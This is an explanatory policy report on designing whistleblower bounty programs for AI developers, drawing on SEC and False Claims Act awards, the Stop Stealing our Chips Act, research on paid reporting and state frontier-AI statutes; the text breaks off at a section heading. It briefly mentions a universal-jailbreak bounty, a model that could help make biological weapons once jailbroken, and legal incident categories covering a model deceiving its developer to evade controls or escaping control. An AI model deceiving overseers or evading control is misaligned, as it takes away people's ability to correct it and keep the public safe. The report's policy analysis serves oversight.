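# Designing whistleblower bounty programs for AI development

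## Whistleblower bounties and where AI law stands

A whistleblower is someone who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger, usually from inside the organization concerned. A whistleblower bounty program pays whistleblowers whose reports meet set conditions. In most programs, the main condition is that the report led to a penalty, and the payment, called an award, is a share of what the authority collects from the violator.

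US law has rewarded whistleblowers since at least 1863, when Congress passed the False Claims Act so that private citizens could sue suppliers who cheated the Union army during the Civil War and keep part of the recovery. The best-known modern program belongs to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Congress created the program in 2010 in the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis.

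AI development has no whistleblower bounty program of its own. An engineer who reports that a developer hid a dangerous test result can claim legal protection in some places, but no US federal program pays for that report alone. Some programs built for other purposes would pay if the same conduct also defrauded investors or the government, and a bill before Congress would pay for reports of illegal exports, including exports of AI chips.

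### Protection, bug bounties and leaks

Most whistleblower laws offer no payment for information. They forbid retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, harassment, blacklisting or other harm for reporting, and let the victim sue. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the bill on illegal exports, provides both protection from retaliation and awards for information, under separate conditions. A worker fired for reporting could win back her job and twice her lost pay, even if the government never fined anyone. She would receive an award only if her information led to a fine. Protection reduces what a person loses by reporting, while an award adds a gain that depends on the quality of the information.

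A bug bounty is a payment from a company to someone, usually an outsider, who finds a flaw in its product. AI developers run several bounty programs. In August 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards on many subjects at once. The company sets the terms, receives the report and decides how much to pay. This arrangement works for flaws the company wants to hear about, but it doesn't help an employee who knows that managers saw a failed safety test and released the model anyway, because the managers already know and have no reason to pay her for telling them.

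Some people have also offered money for leaks to the public. In 2015 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began raising a $100,000 reward for the secret text of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement then under negotiation. A bounty program instead pays for disclosure to an authority, which can check the claim and keep the source confidential. The SEC, for example, refuses to pay people who never submitted their information to the Commission. Another reason to keep AI bounties separate from rewards for public leaks is that the files that prove a violation may include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or weapons-related instructions, and publishing those could do more damage than the violation did.

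### One SEC award from start to finish

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes an award of about $2 million to a whistleblower who alerted staff to a possible ongoing investment fraud. To protect the people involved, the SEC discloses little about such cases, but its rules set the steps that any award must go through.

The process begins with a report, which the SEC calls a tip. The whistleblower must submit it voluntarily, which means before the SEC or another listed authority has asked about the subject. The report must also contain original information, meaning information from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis that the SEC did not already have. Analysis counts because an outsider can sometimes work out from public records what nobody else has noticed.

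The information then has to lead to a successful enforcement action with monetary sanctions (fines or other sums imposed on the violator) of more than $1 million. In the $2 million case, the report caused the SEC to open its investigation. Information can also qualify by improving an investigation already under way. One group of joint whistleblowers met enforcement staff many times and shared about $12 million after their help allowed staff to widen the investigation and the charges. Someone whose report played no part in the case gets no award, even if the report was accurate.

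The SEC posts a public notice of each successful action above the $1 million threshold, and the whistleblower must then apply for an award within 90 days. Staff make a preliminary determination, and the Commission issues the final order.

By law, the awards in a case must total 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30 percent if that is no more than $5 million and nothing counts against the claim, though limited assistance can overcome the presumption. In other cases, the SEC weighs several factors, the most important being the significance of the information. Help to investigators, the law enforcement interest and use of the company's own reporting channels can also raise the percentage. Unreasonable delay, involvement in the misconduct and interference with internal reporting can lower it. In fiscal 2025,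 the SEC reduced eight awards for delay, four for the whistleblower's own involvement and none for interference.

The SEC's summary of the $2 million award omits the sum collected, but because awards range from 10 to 30 percent of collections, the sum was between about $6.7 million and $20 million. The SEC paid the award from the Investor Protection Fund, which it fills with sanctions that violators have paid.

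In a September 2025 case, by contrast, the SEC paid nothing to a whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions to its staff, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped prepare subpoenas. The SEC credited this person with saving considerable resources but made no award because it had collected no money by the time of the final order. An AI bounty program that copied the SEC's design would likewise pay only if somebody broke a law, the authority imposed a large enough sanction, and the violator actually paid. A whistleblower who reported a serious danger that broke no law would therefore receive nothing.

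### Why the evidence sits with insiders

Much of what an authority would need to know about unsafe AI development exists only inside a few companies. Outsiders can query a released model, but they can't see how an earlier version behaved in testing, what is in the training logs, or whether a manager overruled a written warning from the safety staff. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. They added that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

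Financial fraud is a little easier to detect from outside a company than a suppressed AI test result. Fraud tends to leave accounts that do not add up and investors who complain about their losses, while a suppressed test result may leave no outside trace until the system causes harm.

Whistleblowers are one of several sources of this evidence. Legislators can also order companies to report incidents or to admit auditors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of proposal, including a reworked version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill, that would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build new models. But an incident report depends on the candor of the company that files it, and an auditor has to know what to ask for. A bounty could partly address these weaknesses by encouraging an employee who saw the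 original test result to tell the authority that the filing left it out. Reporting duties in turn support bounty programs, because a false filing is a clear legal violation that a program can pay people to report.

### Current AI law protects and rarely pays

Most AI whistleblower laws and bills protect whistleblowers from retaliation but don't pay them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the Act, but offers those employees no award. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which extends to breaches of the EU's AI Act, also provides protection without payment. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would likewise provide only protection.

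For now, an insider at an AI company can qualify for a bounty only by fitting the report into a program meant for something else. Two existing programs are realistic options.

The SEC program covers AI companies that deceive investors, including private companies, because the rules against fraud apply whenever a company sells securities. In March 2024 the SEC settled charges against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had made false claims about their use of AI. The penalties were $225,000 and $175,000. The cases show that the SEC will act on false statements about AI, but both penalties were well below the $1 million required for a whistleblower award. A large developer that raised billions of dollars while lying about its safety testing could face a larger penalty, but the SEC would have to show that the lie mattered to investors. The program would not pay for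 a tip about a company that told its investors the truth and endangered only the public.

The False Claims Act covers companies that cheat the federal government. A whistleblower files a lawsuit on the government's behalf, at first in secret, and the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. A successful whistleblower normally gets 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the department joins the case and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. In the most useful example for AI, a cybersecurity case, Pennsylvania State University agreed in October 2024 to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had failed to meet security requirements in contracts involving the Defense Department and NASA. Matthew Decker, a former chief information officer of the university's Applied Research Laboratory, brought the suit and received $250,000, or 20 percent of the settlement. An AI developer could face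 the same kind of claim if it sold a model to a federal agency and misstated how it had tested or secured that model, but the Act does not apply where no government money is at stake.

### The Stop Stealing our Chips Act

The closest thing to an AI bounty in current US legislation concerns hardware. US export controls require a license to send certain goods and technology abroad and restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces these controls but has no bounty program of its own. *Johnson in Committee* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Julie Johnson, reports that at a House hearing in July 2026 she questioned the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, about its lack of whistleblower protections.

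The Stop Stealing our Chips Act (S. 1473) would add both whistleblower protections and awards. Despite its title, it covers any violation of the Export Control Reform Act or the rules under it, so it would apply to software or model weights if Commerce required a license for them. Anyone could report, including noncitizens, except federal employees acting within their duties and people on certain government blacklists. Whistleblowers could stay anonymous, with or without a lawyer, until collecting an award.

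Under the text the U.S. Senate passed, the Secretary of Commerce would have 60 days from receiving a report to decide whether it was credible. If it was, the Secretary would have to open a formal investigation and update the whistleblower at least every 90 days. To be eligible for an award, whistleblowers would have to submit their information with a declaration under penalty of perjury, and the Secretary could bar people who repeatedly submitted reports that were not credible. Fines from cases that began with or depended on a whistleblower would go into a dedicated fund, which would pay for the awards and much of the cost of running the program.

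The award would be 10 to 30 percent of the fine collected, the same range as the SEC's. Awards could be large because export law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. If a reseller diverted $10 million of chips and paid the maximum $20 million, the award would be between $2 million and $6 million. The fine would not have to reach $1 million, so a report about a small smuggler could also earn an award.

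The Senate bill's weak point is that it says only that the Secretary "may" pay eligible whistleblowers, whereas Dodd-Frank requires the SEC to pay them. The 10 percent floor applies only if the Secretary decides to make an award, so an employee deciding whether to risk their career would have to trust the department's goodwill. Representative Kean (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a House version that fixes this and changes several other terms.

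| Term | U.S. Senate text | Kean text |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to an eligible whistleblower | Secretary "may" pay | Secretary "shall" pay |
| Smallest fine that qualifies | No minimum | More than $1 million |
| Share of the fine collected | 10–30% | 10–30% |
| Violations before the law takes effect | Not addressed | Covered, if the report comes afterwards |
| Several whistleblowers | Equal split for a joint report | Secretary divides the award |
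| Updates to the whistleblower | Within 90 days, then at least every 90 | Within 60 days, then at least every 180 |
| Money the fund keeps at year's end | Estimate of outstanding awards | $100 million or pending awards, whichever is greater |

Kean's House version is better for a whistleblower with evidence of a large violation, who could count on being paid. Someone reporting a small violation would get nothing under it, so the Senate version is better for them.

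Both versions tie the award to a fine, but export enforcement does not always end in one. Lau and colleagues, drawing on reporting by The New York Times, described the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. In November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts what exporters may send to the companies named on it. Such a listing seriously harms a business that depends on American chips, but because it is not a fine, an insider whose evidence led only to the listing would have no claim to an award. The Senate text includes forfeited property among the outcomes the program is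 meant to reward, but it bases the award on fines alone.

The 60-day rule might have helped in a case like this, because it would require the department to decide early whether a report was credible. But it would not require the department to finish the case or impose a fine, and the Senate text gives the whistleblower no way to appeal a decision that a report lacked credibility.

Support for the bill has been broad. A House committee voted 43 to 1 on April 22 in favor of the House companion, H.R. 6322 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). On May 20, Senator John Barrasso asked to bring S. 1473 straight to the Senate floor with a substitute text from Senator Mike Rounds. The Congressional Record notes no objection, and the bill passed that day. It then moved to the House, an action that Congress Docket's bill-tracking page, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, dates to May 21.

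Since then its best chance has been the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress passes every year, often with unrelated measures attached. Kean offered his version as an amendment to that bill in June. According to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026), the House approved its defense bill in July with several amendments, but there is no clear sign that Kean's was one of them.

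By early December negotiators were settling the final text. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had cleared three other chip bills for inclusion: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. Lau and colleagues listed the same three, plus the BLADE Act, among the proposals in circulation. Neither account mentions the whistleblower bill. It may still be in the package, since a measure that drew almost no opposition would attract less press than a ban on chip sales, but a drafter should treat it as a model and not as law. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will hold the majority in both chambers.

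## Whether paying for reports works

Anyone drafting an AI whistleblower law must first decide whether to pay whistleblowers or only protect them, as California and the European Union do. Awards cost money, require an office to administer them, and invite the objection that they attract liars and put off honest people. They are worth the trouble only if they bring in useful reports that protection alone would not, or if the prospect of such reports makes companies behave better.

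There is no AI bounty program to study, so the evidence comes from fraud against the US government, accounting fraud, laboratory games and an experiment in Afghan schools. Almost none of it compares a paid program with an unpaid one that protects whistleblowers well, which is the comparison a drafter would most want.

### Why people report

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses past whistleblower cases to advise on an AI program. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes per case reading interviews and news reports, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organization, the wrongdoing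 and the motives. Many of their results are ranges because the sources left some points unclear. The lower figure counts only the clear cases, and the upper figure adds the doubtful ones.

At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. Money played a part for eight people (27 percent), including those who hoped for an outside award and those who hoped to gain from their own employer, such as an auditor who expects a payoff for uncovering misconduct. Only Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, may have acted for money alone.

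Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Between 20 and 30 percent unjustly lost their jobs, and at least four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent, although 17 to 30 percent ended up better off. At least 43 percent had feared retaliation beforehand, and at least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organization, but at least 83 percent eventually went outside it.

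Only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so the 87 and 27 percent figures are weak evidence that conscience drives whistleblowers and money hardly matters. One of those four, John Barnett, had filed a retaliation complaint, which can compensate a worker for mistreatment but is not a claim to an award for information. Most of the 30 had no award to hope for, which would explain why few of them had one in mind.

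The sample also leaves out the people an award is most likely to influence. Beri and Baker included only famous cases in which the whistleblower was eventually heard. They looked for information on colleagues who knew about the wrongdoing and stayed silent, but found too little to publish. Many of those colleagues may have had the same moral objections but decided they couldn't afford to act on them.

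Beri and Baker also cite a 2010 study by Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello of 26 people who had sued pharmaceutical companies under the False Claims Act. Although they stood to collect a share of any recovery, the motives they cited most were integrity, justice and altruism. People may flatter themselves when they explain their own conduct, but the result at least fits the view that awards help conscientious people come forward and do not simply replace them with greedy ones. Half of the 26 also reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia.

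### More money and more lawsuits

In 2010, Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared large corporate frauds in industries where whistleblower awards were available with those in industries where they were not. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) recounts their finding that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds where the False Claims Act could reward them and 14 percent where it could not. But industries that sell to the government differ from others in many ways, including how closely officials watch them, so awards may explain only part of the gap.

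*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses a better test. Three US federal appeals court rulings, issued at different times, raised what whistleblowers could expect to gain under the False Claims Act, either by strengthening their position in settlement talks or by increasing the damages or penalties available. Each ruling bound only the trial courts in that appeals court's region. The paper therefore compares how filings changed in the affected regions and in the rest of the country, using more than 5,000 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012.

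The affected courts received 6.9 percent more lawsuits. The Justice Department's investigations became 36.5 percent longer on average, the share of cases it joined rose by 3.2 percent, and the share that settled rose by 3 percent. If the extra money had mainly attracted weak claims, the department would probably have dismissed many of them quickly and settled a smaller share. Longer investigations could just mean more confusing cases, but the increase in settlements suggests that the additional reports were worth having. Whistleblowers were no less likely to raise the problem inside the company before suing, although employers often fear that they will be.

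Even so, an office that offers awards should expect most reports to lead nowhere. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), an earlier paper on False Claims Act suits, found that only 30 percent of cases settled and that only half of the whistleblowers had first reported internally. The later paper found that larger awards did not reduce the share of good reports.

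The main limitation for a drafter is that the rulings only made a generous program somewhat more generous. They do not show how many people would come forward if a law that had offered only protection began to offer rewards as well.

Dey and colleagues also followed up to 1,168 of the whistleblowers through public records and compared them with coworkers of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs. Even ten years later, the whistleblowers' annual income was lower by as much as 8.6 percent, or $6,500. The average whistleblower's expected award was about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for about 21 years. Both figures are rough. The researchers estimated income from the typical income in each person's neighborhood, so they may have missed pay cuts that didn't force a move. The $140,000 is an average across people who won a great deal and people who won nothing.

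### Deterrence

A bounty program could also deter violations, because managers who know that any employee might be paid to report them have more reason to obey the law. In its first ten years, the SEC program received more than 52,000 tips and paid over $1.1 billion to 214 whistleblowers, but Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* points out that these figures do not prove the program deterred anyone. The number of tips could rise because there is more fraud or because people report a larger share of it.

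Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, measured how Medicare spending changed after whistleblowers sued. Medicare is the US health insurance program for people over 65 and the disabled, and he used its claims from 1999 to 2016. He grouped dozens of lawsuits against hundreds of defendants into four case studies, each about one kind of overbilling. For each, he compared spending on the treatments that whistleblowers had called fraudulent with spending on similar care that the lawsuits did not involve. When providers switched to a substitute treatment, he subtracted its cost from the savings.

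The four groups of lawsuits produced $1.9 billion in settlements. Over the five years after the suits began, Medicare spent $18.9 billion less on the disputed treatments than the comparison predicted. The whole False Claims Act whistleblower system cost the federal government less than $108.5 million in 2018, when whistleblowers recovered $2.1 billion. Leder-Luis checked patients' health for only one of the treatments and found no sign that the lawsuits had harmed it.

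The savings were about ten times the settlements, but that ratio comes from four of the largest successful cases and varied widely among them. Leder-Luis also measured what the lawsuits achieved without testing whether the awards caused them. Some might have been filed without awards, or government investigators might have found the same fraud later. His result is still useful to someone drafting an AI bounty program, because it means the fine can greatly understate the value of a report when the report stops something that would otherwise have continued.

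*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) came closer to testing the effect of introducing a bounty program. The SEC program covered all public companies at about the same time, so there was no obvious comparison group. But some companies were already exposed to whistleblower awards under state law. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had False Claims Acts broad enough to cover financial fraud, so an employee could seek an award if a company deceived investors and the state's pension fund held its shares. Berger and Lee compared these companies with others that became exposed to awards only when the SEC program began in 2011.

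Berger and Lee could not observe undetected fraud, so they used the F-score, a formula that uses a company's accounts to estimate the probability that someone manipulated them. Among the newly exposed companies, this estimated probability fell 12 to 22 percent relative to the others. Using a separate estimate that 11.2 percent of large public companies are committing fraud at any time, they calculated that the program prevented fraud at about 1.9 percent of such companies.

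The Dodd-Frank Act introduced awards and protection from retaliation together, so the awards may not explain the whole effect. But Berger and Lee found that the state laws deterred more fraud where they offered whistleblowers more money, which is hard to explain if only protection mattered. They did not estimate what the program cost companies or the government.

### Laboratory experiments

Researchers studying real companies see only the wrongdoing that someone discovers. In a laboratory experiment, they can see all the wrongdoing and change one condition at a time.

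Butler and colleagues recruited 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara and assigned some of them to small firms, each with a manager and two employees. The firms first solved puzzles together to build some loyalty. The manager could then break the rules to earn money for the firm, including its employees, while taking a little from each of six bystanders. Employees stated in advance whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and cost a guilty manager $7. In half of the conditions, an employee who reported received a $5 award.

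Butler and colleagues found that the awards significantly increased reporting. They also tested the effect of public opinion by letting the bystanders send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face. The prospect of being judged made employees more willing to report when the bystanders knew that the manager's conduct had cost them money, and less willing when the bystanders didn't know. Adding an award did not substantially weaken the desire for approval. Butler and colleagues concluded that programs should pay whistleblowers and should also shield them from publicity when the public cannot easily see the harm.

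This experiment does not fully settle the choice between payment and protection. Employees lost $2.50 by reporting without an award and gained $2.50 by reporting with one. The experiment did not test full legal protection, which would remove the loss without adding a gain. The sums were also tiny, and nobody risked a career.

Wallmeier (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, tested protection. The paper is mainly an experiment, with a short survey of earlier work, although Beri and Baker cite it as a literature review. A manager could embezzle money from a third party, and an employee could report the manager, truthfully or falsely. The two then played a game in which both could profit if the manager trusted the employee with money. In some rounds, employees who reported had immunity, meaning the manager could not take money from them afterwards. In some sessions, they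 had anonymity, meaning the manager learned of a report only after deciding whether to trust them.

In Wallmeier's experiment, protection led to more honest reports and less embezzlement, but also to more false reports. Managers trusted employees less when the employees had both immunity and anonymity. Wallmeier's explanation is that managers had been treating silence about embezzlement as a sign of loyalty, and they lost that sign once protection had deterred most embezzlement and left little to stay silent about. False reports and damaged trust, which critics often blame on paying whistleblowers, both appeared without any awards, so a legislature can't avoid them by choosing protection alone.

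Measures other than payment can also encourage reporting. Wallmeier's survey describes an experiment by Schmolke and Utikal in which rewards, fines for staying silent and plain instructions to report each made reporting more likely. An AI law could require certain staff to report specified dangers. This would cost less than awards, but it would expose employees who kept quiet out of fear to punishment.

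### When money crowds out conscience

The most serious objection to awards is that they may deter people who would have reported without pay, an effect psychologists and economists call crowding out. Someone who sees reporting as a duty may feel that payment turns it into a sale, or worry that others will see it that way.

The legal scholars Feldman and Lobel made this objection more specific in 2010, when they found that rewards can be unnecessary, or even harmful, where people already see the conduct as plainly immoral. According to Butler and colleagues, the data came from scenario-based surveys, so they reflect what people expect they would do, which may differ from what they would do with a job at stake. But the idea is plausible. An engineer who believes her company is about to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon probably needs a safe way to report it more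 than she needs money. An award is more likely to influence a colleague who notices that a required filing misstates a test result, since that is a real violation but one that would trouble few people.

*Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, by Leslie Berger, Stephen Perreault and James Wainberg, suggests that incentive programs can also discourage some reports. The researchers gave 166 graduate accounting students descriptions of a fraud and asked how likely it was that someone would report it. According to ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018), the students thought a report more likely when the whistleblower would receive an award. But in some situations, they thought a report less likely with an incentive program than without one. The researchers had predicted this for cases that would not earn an award, reasoning that a program can lead people to think about money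 and therefore stay silent when they won't be paid.

That matters a great deal for AI, because any program will leave some dangers out. If the students judged correctly, the $1 million minimum in Kean's version of the chip bill could discourage some people from reporting small violations that they would have reported under a law with no awards. It could also discourage reports of serious dangers that no rule yet forbids. This is only one experiment, about students' predictions, but a drafter can reduce the risk at little expense by protecting and acknowledging every good-faith report, whether or not it qualifies for payment.

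*Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin, 2021) provides the strongest evidence of crowding out because it involved real employees and real colleagues. Fiorin's team phoned 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education at 151 schools and asked them in confidence which colleagues had been absent. The team offered some of them money for each absent colleague they named. It also assured some that the ministry would never see their answers, and warned others that the ministry might, giving examples of the penalties.

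| What employees were told | Reported an absence, no payment offered | Reported an absence, payment offered |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry might punish absent colleagues | 15% | 10% |
| The ministry would not see the reports | 6% | 12% |

Payments doubled reporting when a report could hurt nobody, but reduced it by a third when a report could hurt someone. The payments were the same in both cases, so the drop can't have happened because they were too small. In later interviews, 42 percent of employees said it was wrong to report a colleague's absence even if they weren't paid for the report, and 69 percent had reservations about reporting one for pay. The payments reduced reporting only in schools where most of the staff disapproved of paid reporting. Paying for reports did not affect how accurate they were.

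Fiorin's employees were informing on individual coworkers, often in small, close communities. The False Claims Act whistleblowers were suing companies, and the California participants were reporting a manager. That difference may explain why money helped in those settings and hurt in Fiorin's, though no one has tested this directly. If that explanation is right, an AI program should work better when it penalizes the company and the executives who made the decision rather than the junior engineer who ran the test.

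On balance, the evidence favors paying for reports. Awards raised reporting in the laboratory, larger awards produced more and slightly better lawsuits, and accounting fraud seems to have fallen when awards became available. Beri and Baker reach the same conclusion, though they acknowledge that experiments on crowding out have conflicting results. But awards should supplement protection rather than replace it. Three quarters of the Afghan employees thought they might face problems for reporting, and those who thought so were about 8 percentage points less likely to report.

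### What carries over to AI

The finding that employees respond to money probably applies to AI companies too, but the effects would probably differ in size because the people, harms and rules are different.

AI developers offer very large sums to recruit staff. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Most employees earn far less, but even ordinary salaries at AI developers make a whistleblower award smaller relative to pay. The $140,000 that a False Claims Act whistleblower could expect was about three years' pay for a rank-and-file worker. For a researcher earning $1 million a year, it would cover an 8.6 percent loss of income, or $86,000 a year, for less than 20 months.

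The SEC's awards have been much larger, averaging about $5 million per recipient in the first ten years, but only about $21,000 per tip received. The per-tip figure is too low as a forecast for a well-placed insider, because many tips were still pending and someone with strong documents has far better odds than the average tipster. But it does show why a high maximum award may not reassure a well-paid employee who is unsure of winning it. A model by Zheng and Nan also predicts that very large awards can reduce reporting by discouraging managers from telling workers about defects, according to the McCombs School of Business in *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*.

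An AI researcher would also find it harder to get a new job. Among 89 False Claims Act whistleblowers whose careers Dey and colleagues traced online, the average person found a new job within about a year, and 52 percent moved to one that was as good or better. About a third changed industry. A hospital billing clerk can find similar work at thousands of employers, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and their staff know one another. If those companies won't hire a whistleblower, she may have to leave the field, and her loss could be much greater than 8.6 percent.

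When a team is small, the company may also be able to guess who reported it, even if the authority never reveals a name. If only six people saw a test result, confidentiality protects each of them less than it would in the organizations Beri and Baker studied, where the median workforce was about 38,000.

The most worrying AI harms have not happened yet. A false Medicare claim has a dollar value, and the government can recover up to three times that amount. A model released after a failed safety test may cause no loss for years, or ever, so a program that pays a share of the penalty may pay the least for reports of the most serious dangers. The Santa Barbara experiment suggests that when the public can't see a harm, people are less willing to report it if they expect others to judge them. The public can't see a harm that hasn't happened, which strengthens the case for keeping AI whistleblowers'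 identities confidential.

It will also be difficult to tell whether an AI bounty program deters violations. Leder-Luis could use years of insurance claims, and Berger and Lee could use audited accounts from companies that followed the same reporting rules. No comparable record exists of how AI developers test and secure their models. Regular incident reports and audits would help create one, especially if they began before the awards.

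Finally, the rules are new. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing they reported. An AI employee may know exactly what her company did but not whether it broke the law, because no court has interpreted the relevant requirement and no regulator has enforced it. Beri and Baker therefore suggest an advice service to help people work out whether they have reasonable grounds to report.

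New rules also leave employees unsure whether anyone will act. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes experiments in which people were willing to report, and misconduct fell substantially, when punishment was severe and certain. An AI authority has to create that confidence by bringing and winning cases, which takes time; advertising awards can't create it. The SEC's program started slowly, so if an AI program produced few useful reports in its first two years, a legislature should not conclude from that alone that paying for them had failed.

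## Choosing which conduct earns an award

A bounty program modeled on the SEC's would miss much of the conduct people fear most from AI developers, because developers could do it without breaking any law. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research organization LawAI, gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that the model, with a little jailbreaking, can give extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Unless some rule forbids the release, the employee who ran the test has no violation to report.

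A drafter therefore has to choose the program's triggers, meaning the kinds of conduct that make a report eligible for an award. There are four candidates:

- breach of a duty in an AI statute
- a false or missing statement to a regulator or the public, including breach of a developer's published safety framework (its own rules for testing and restricting its most capable models)
- breach of export controls or of a license
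- serious danger that breaks no law

A program can use several of these at once, and they overlap. In California, for example, a developer that violates its own safety framework also violates a statute.

### Duties in the AI statutes

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all impose duties on developers of the most capable models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their wording. All three state laws apply to "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most of their duties fall on "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

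| Law | Duties whose breach an insider could report | In force | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments when releasing a model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
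| New York RAISE Act | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours; also file a statement of ownership and contacts | January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
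| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; keep the model secure; give the regulator accurate information | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), but the law's framework duty does not take effect until 2028. An Illinois employee who sees a developer ignore its safety framework in 2027 will not be able to cite that duty.

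None of the three state laws sets a minimum level of safety. A large developer decides in its framework which capabilities are dangerous and what it will do about them, and the law then requires it to follow its own rules. If the framework ruled out releasing a model that could help make biological weapons, the employee in LawAI's example could report the release as a violation, but she probably could not if the framework left the decision to management. A developer may also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Paying for reports of broken promises could therefore encourage companies to promise less, unless the law requires them to make certain promises.

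The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it first appears. California recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

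A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

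Under these definitions, the theft of a dangerous model's weights is not a reportable incident until somebody gets hurt. If thieves copied the weights last week and managers have told nobody, an employee who knows this may have no incident-reporting violation to disclose. She would instead have to show that the company broke the security commitments in its framework or lied about them.

SB 53 reached this form through compromise. Amendments limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's maximum fines were originally $10 million and $30 million, but an amendment cut both by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Fines this low would lead to small awards, or none under a program that copied the SEC's $1 million threshold.

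All frontier developers must report incidents and avoid false statements, but the main penalty clause in each state covers only large ones. A start-up could train a frontier model before it reached the threshold for a large developer, $500 million in annual revenue. If it then concealed an incident, an employee could prove the violation and still receive nothing, because there would be no fine to share. A legislature could fix this by extending the fines to all frontier developers.

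A state program also depends on the state's duties for AI developers staying in force. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), the whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg note that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at stopping states from regulating AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and any bounty tied to the overridden duties would lapse too.

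### False and missing statements

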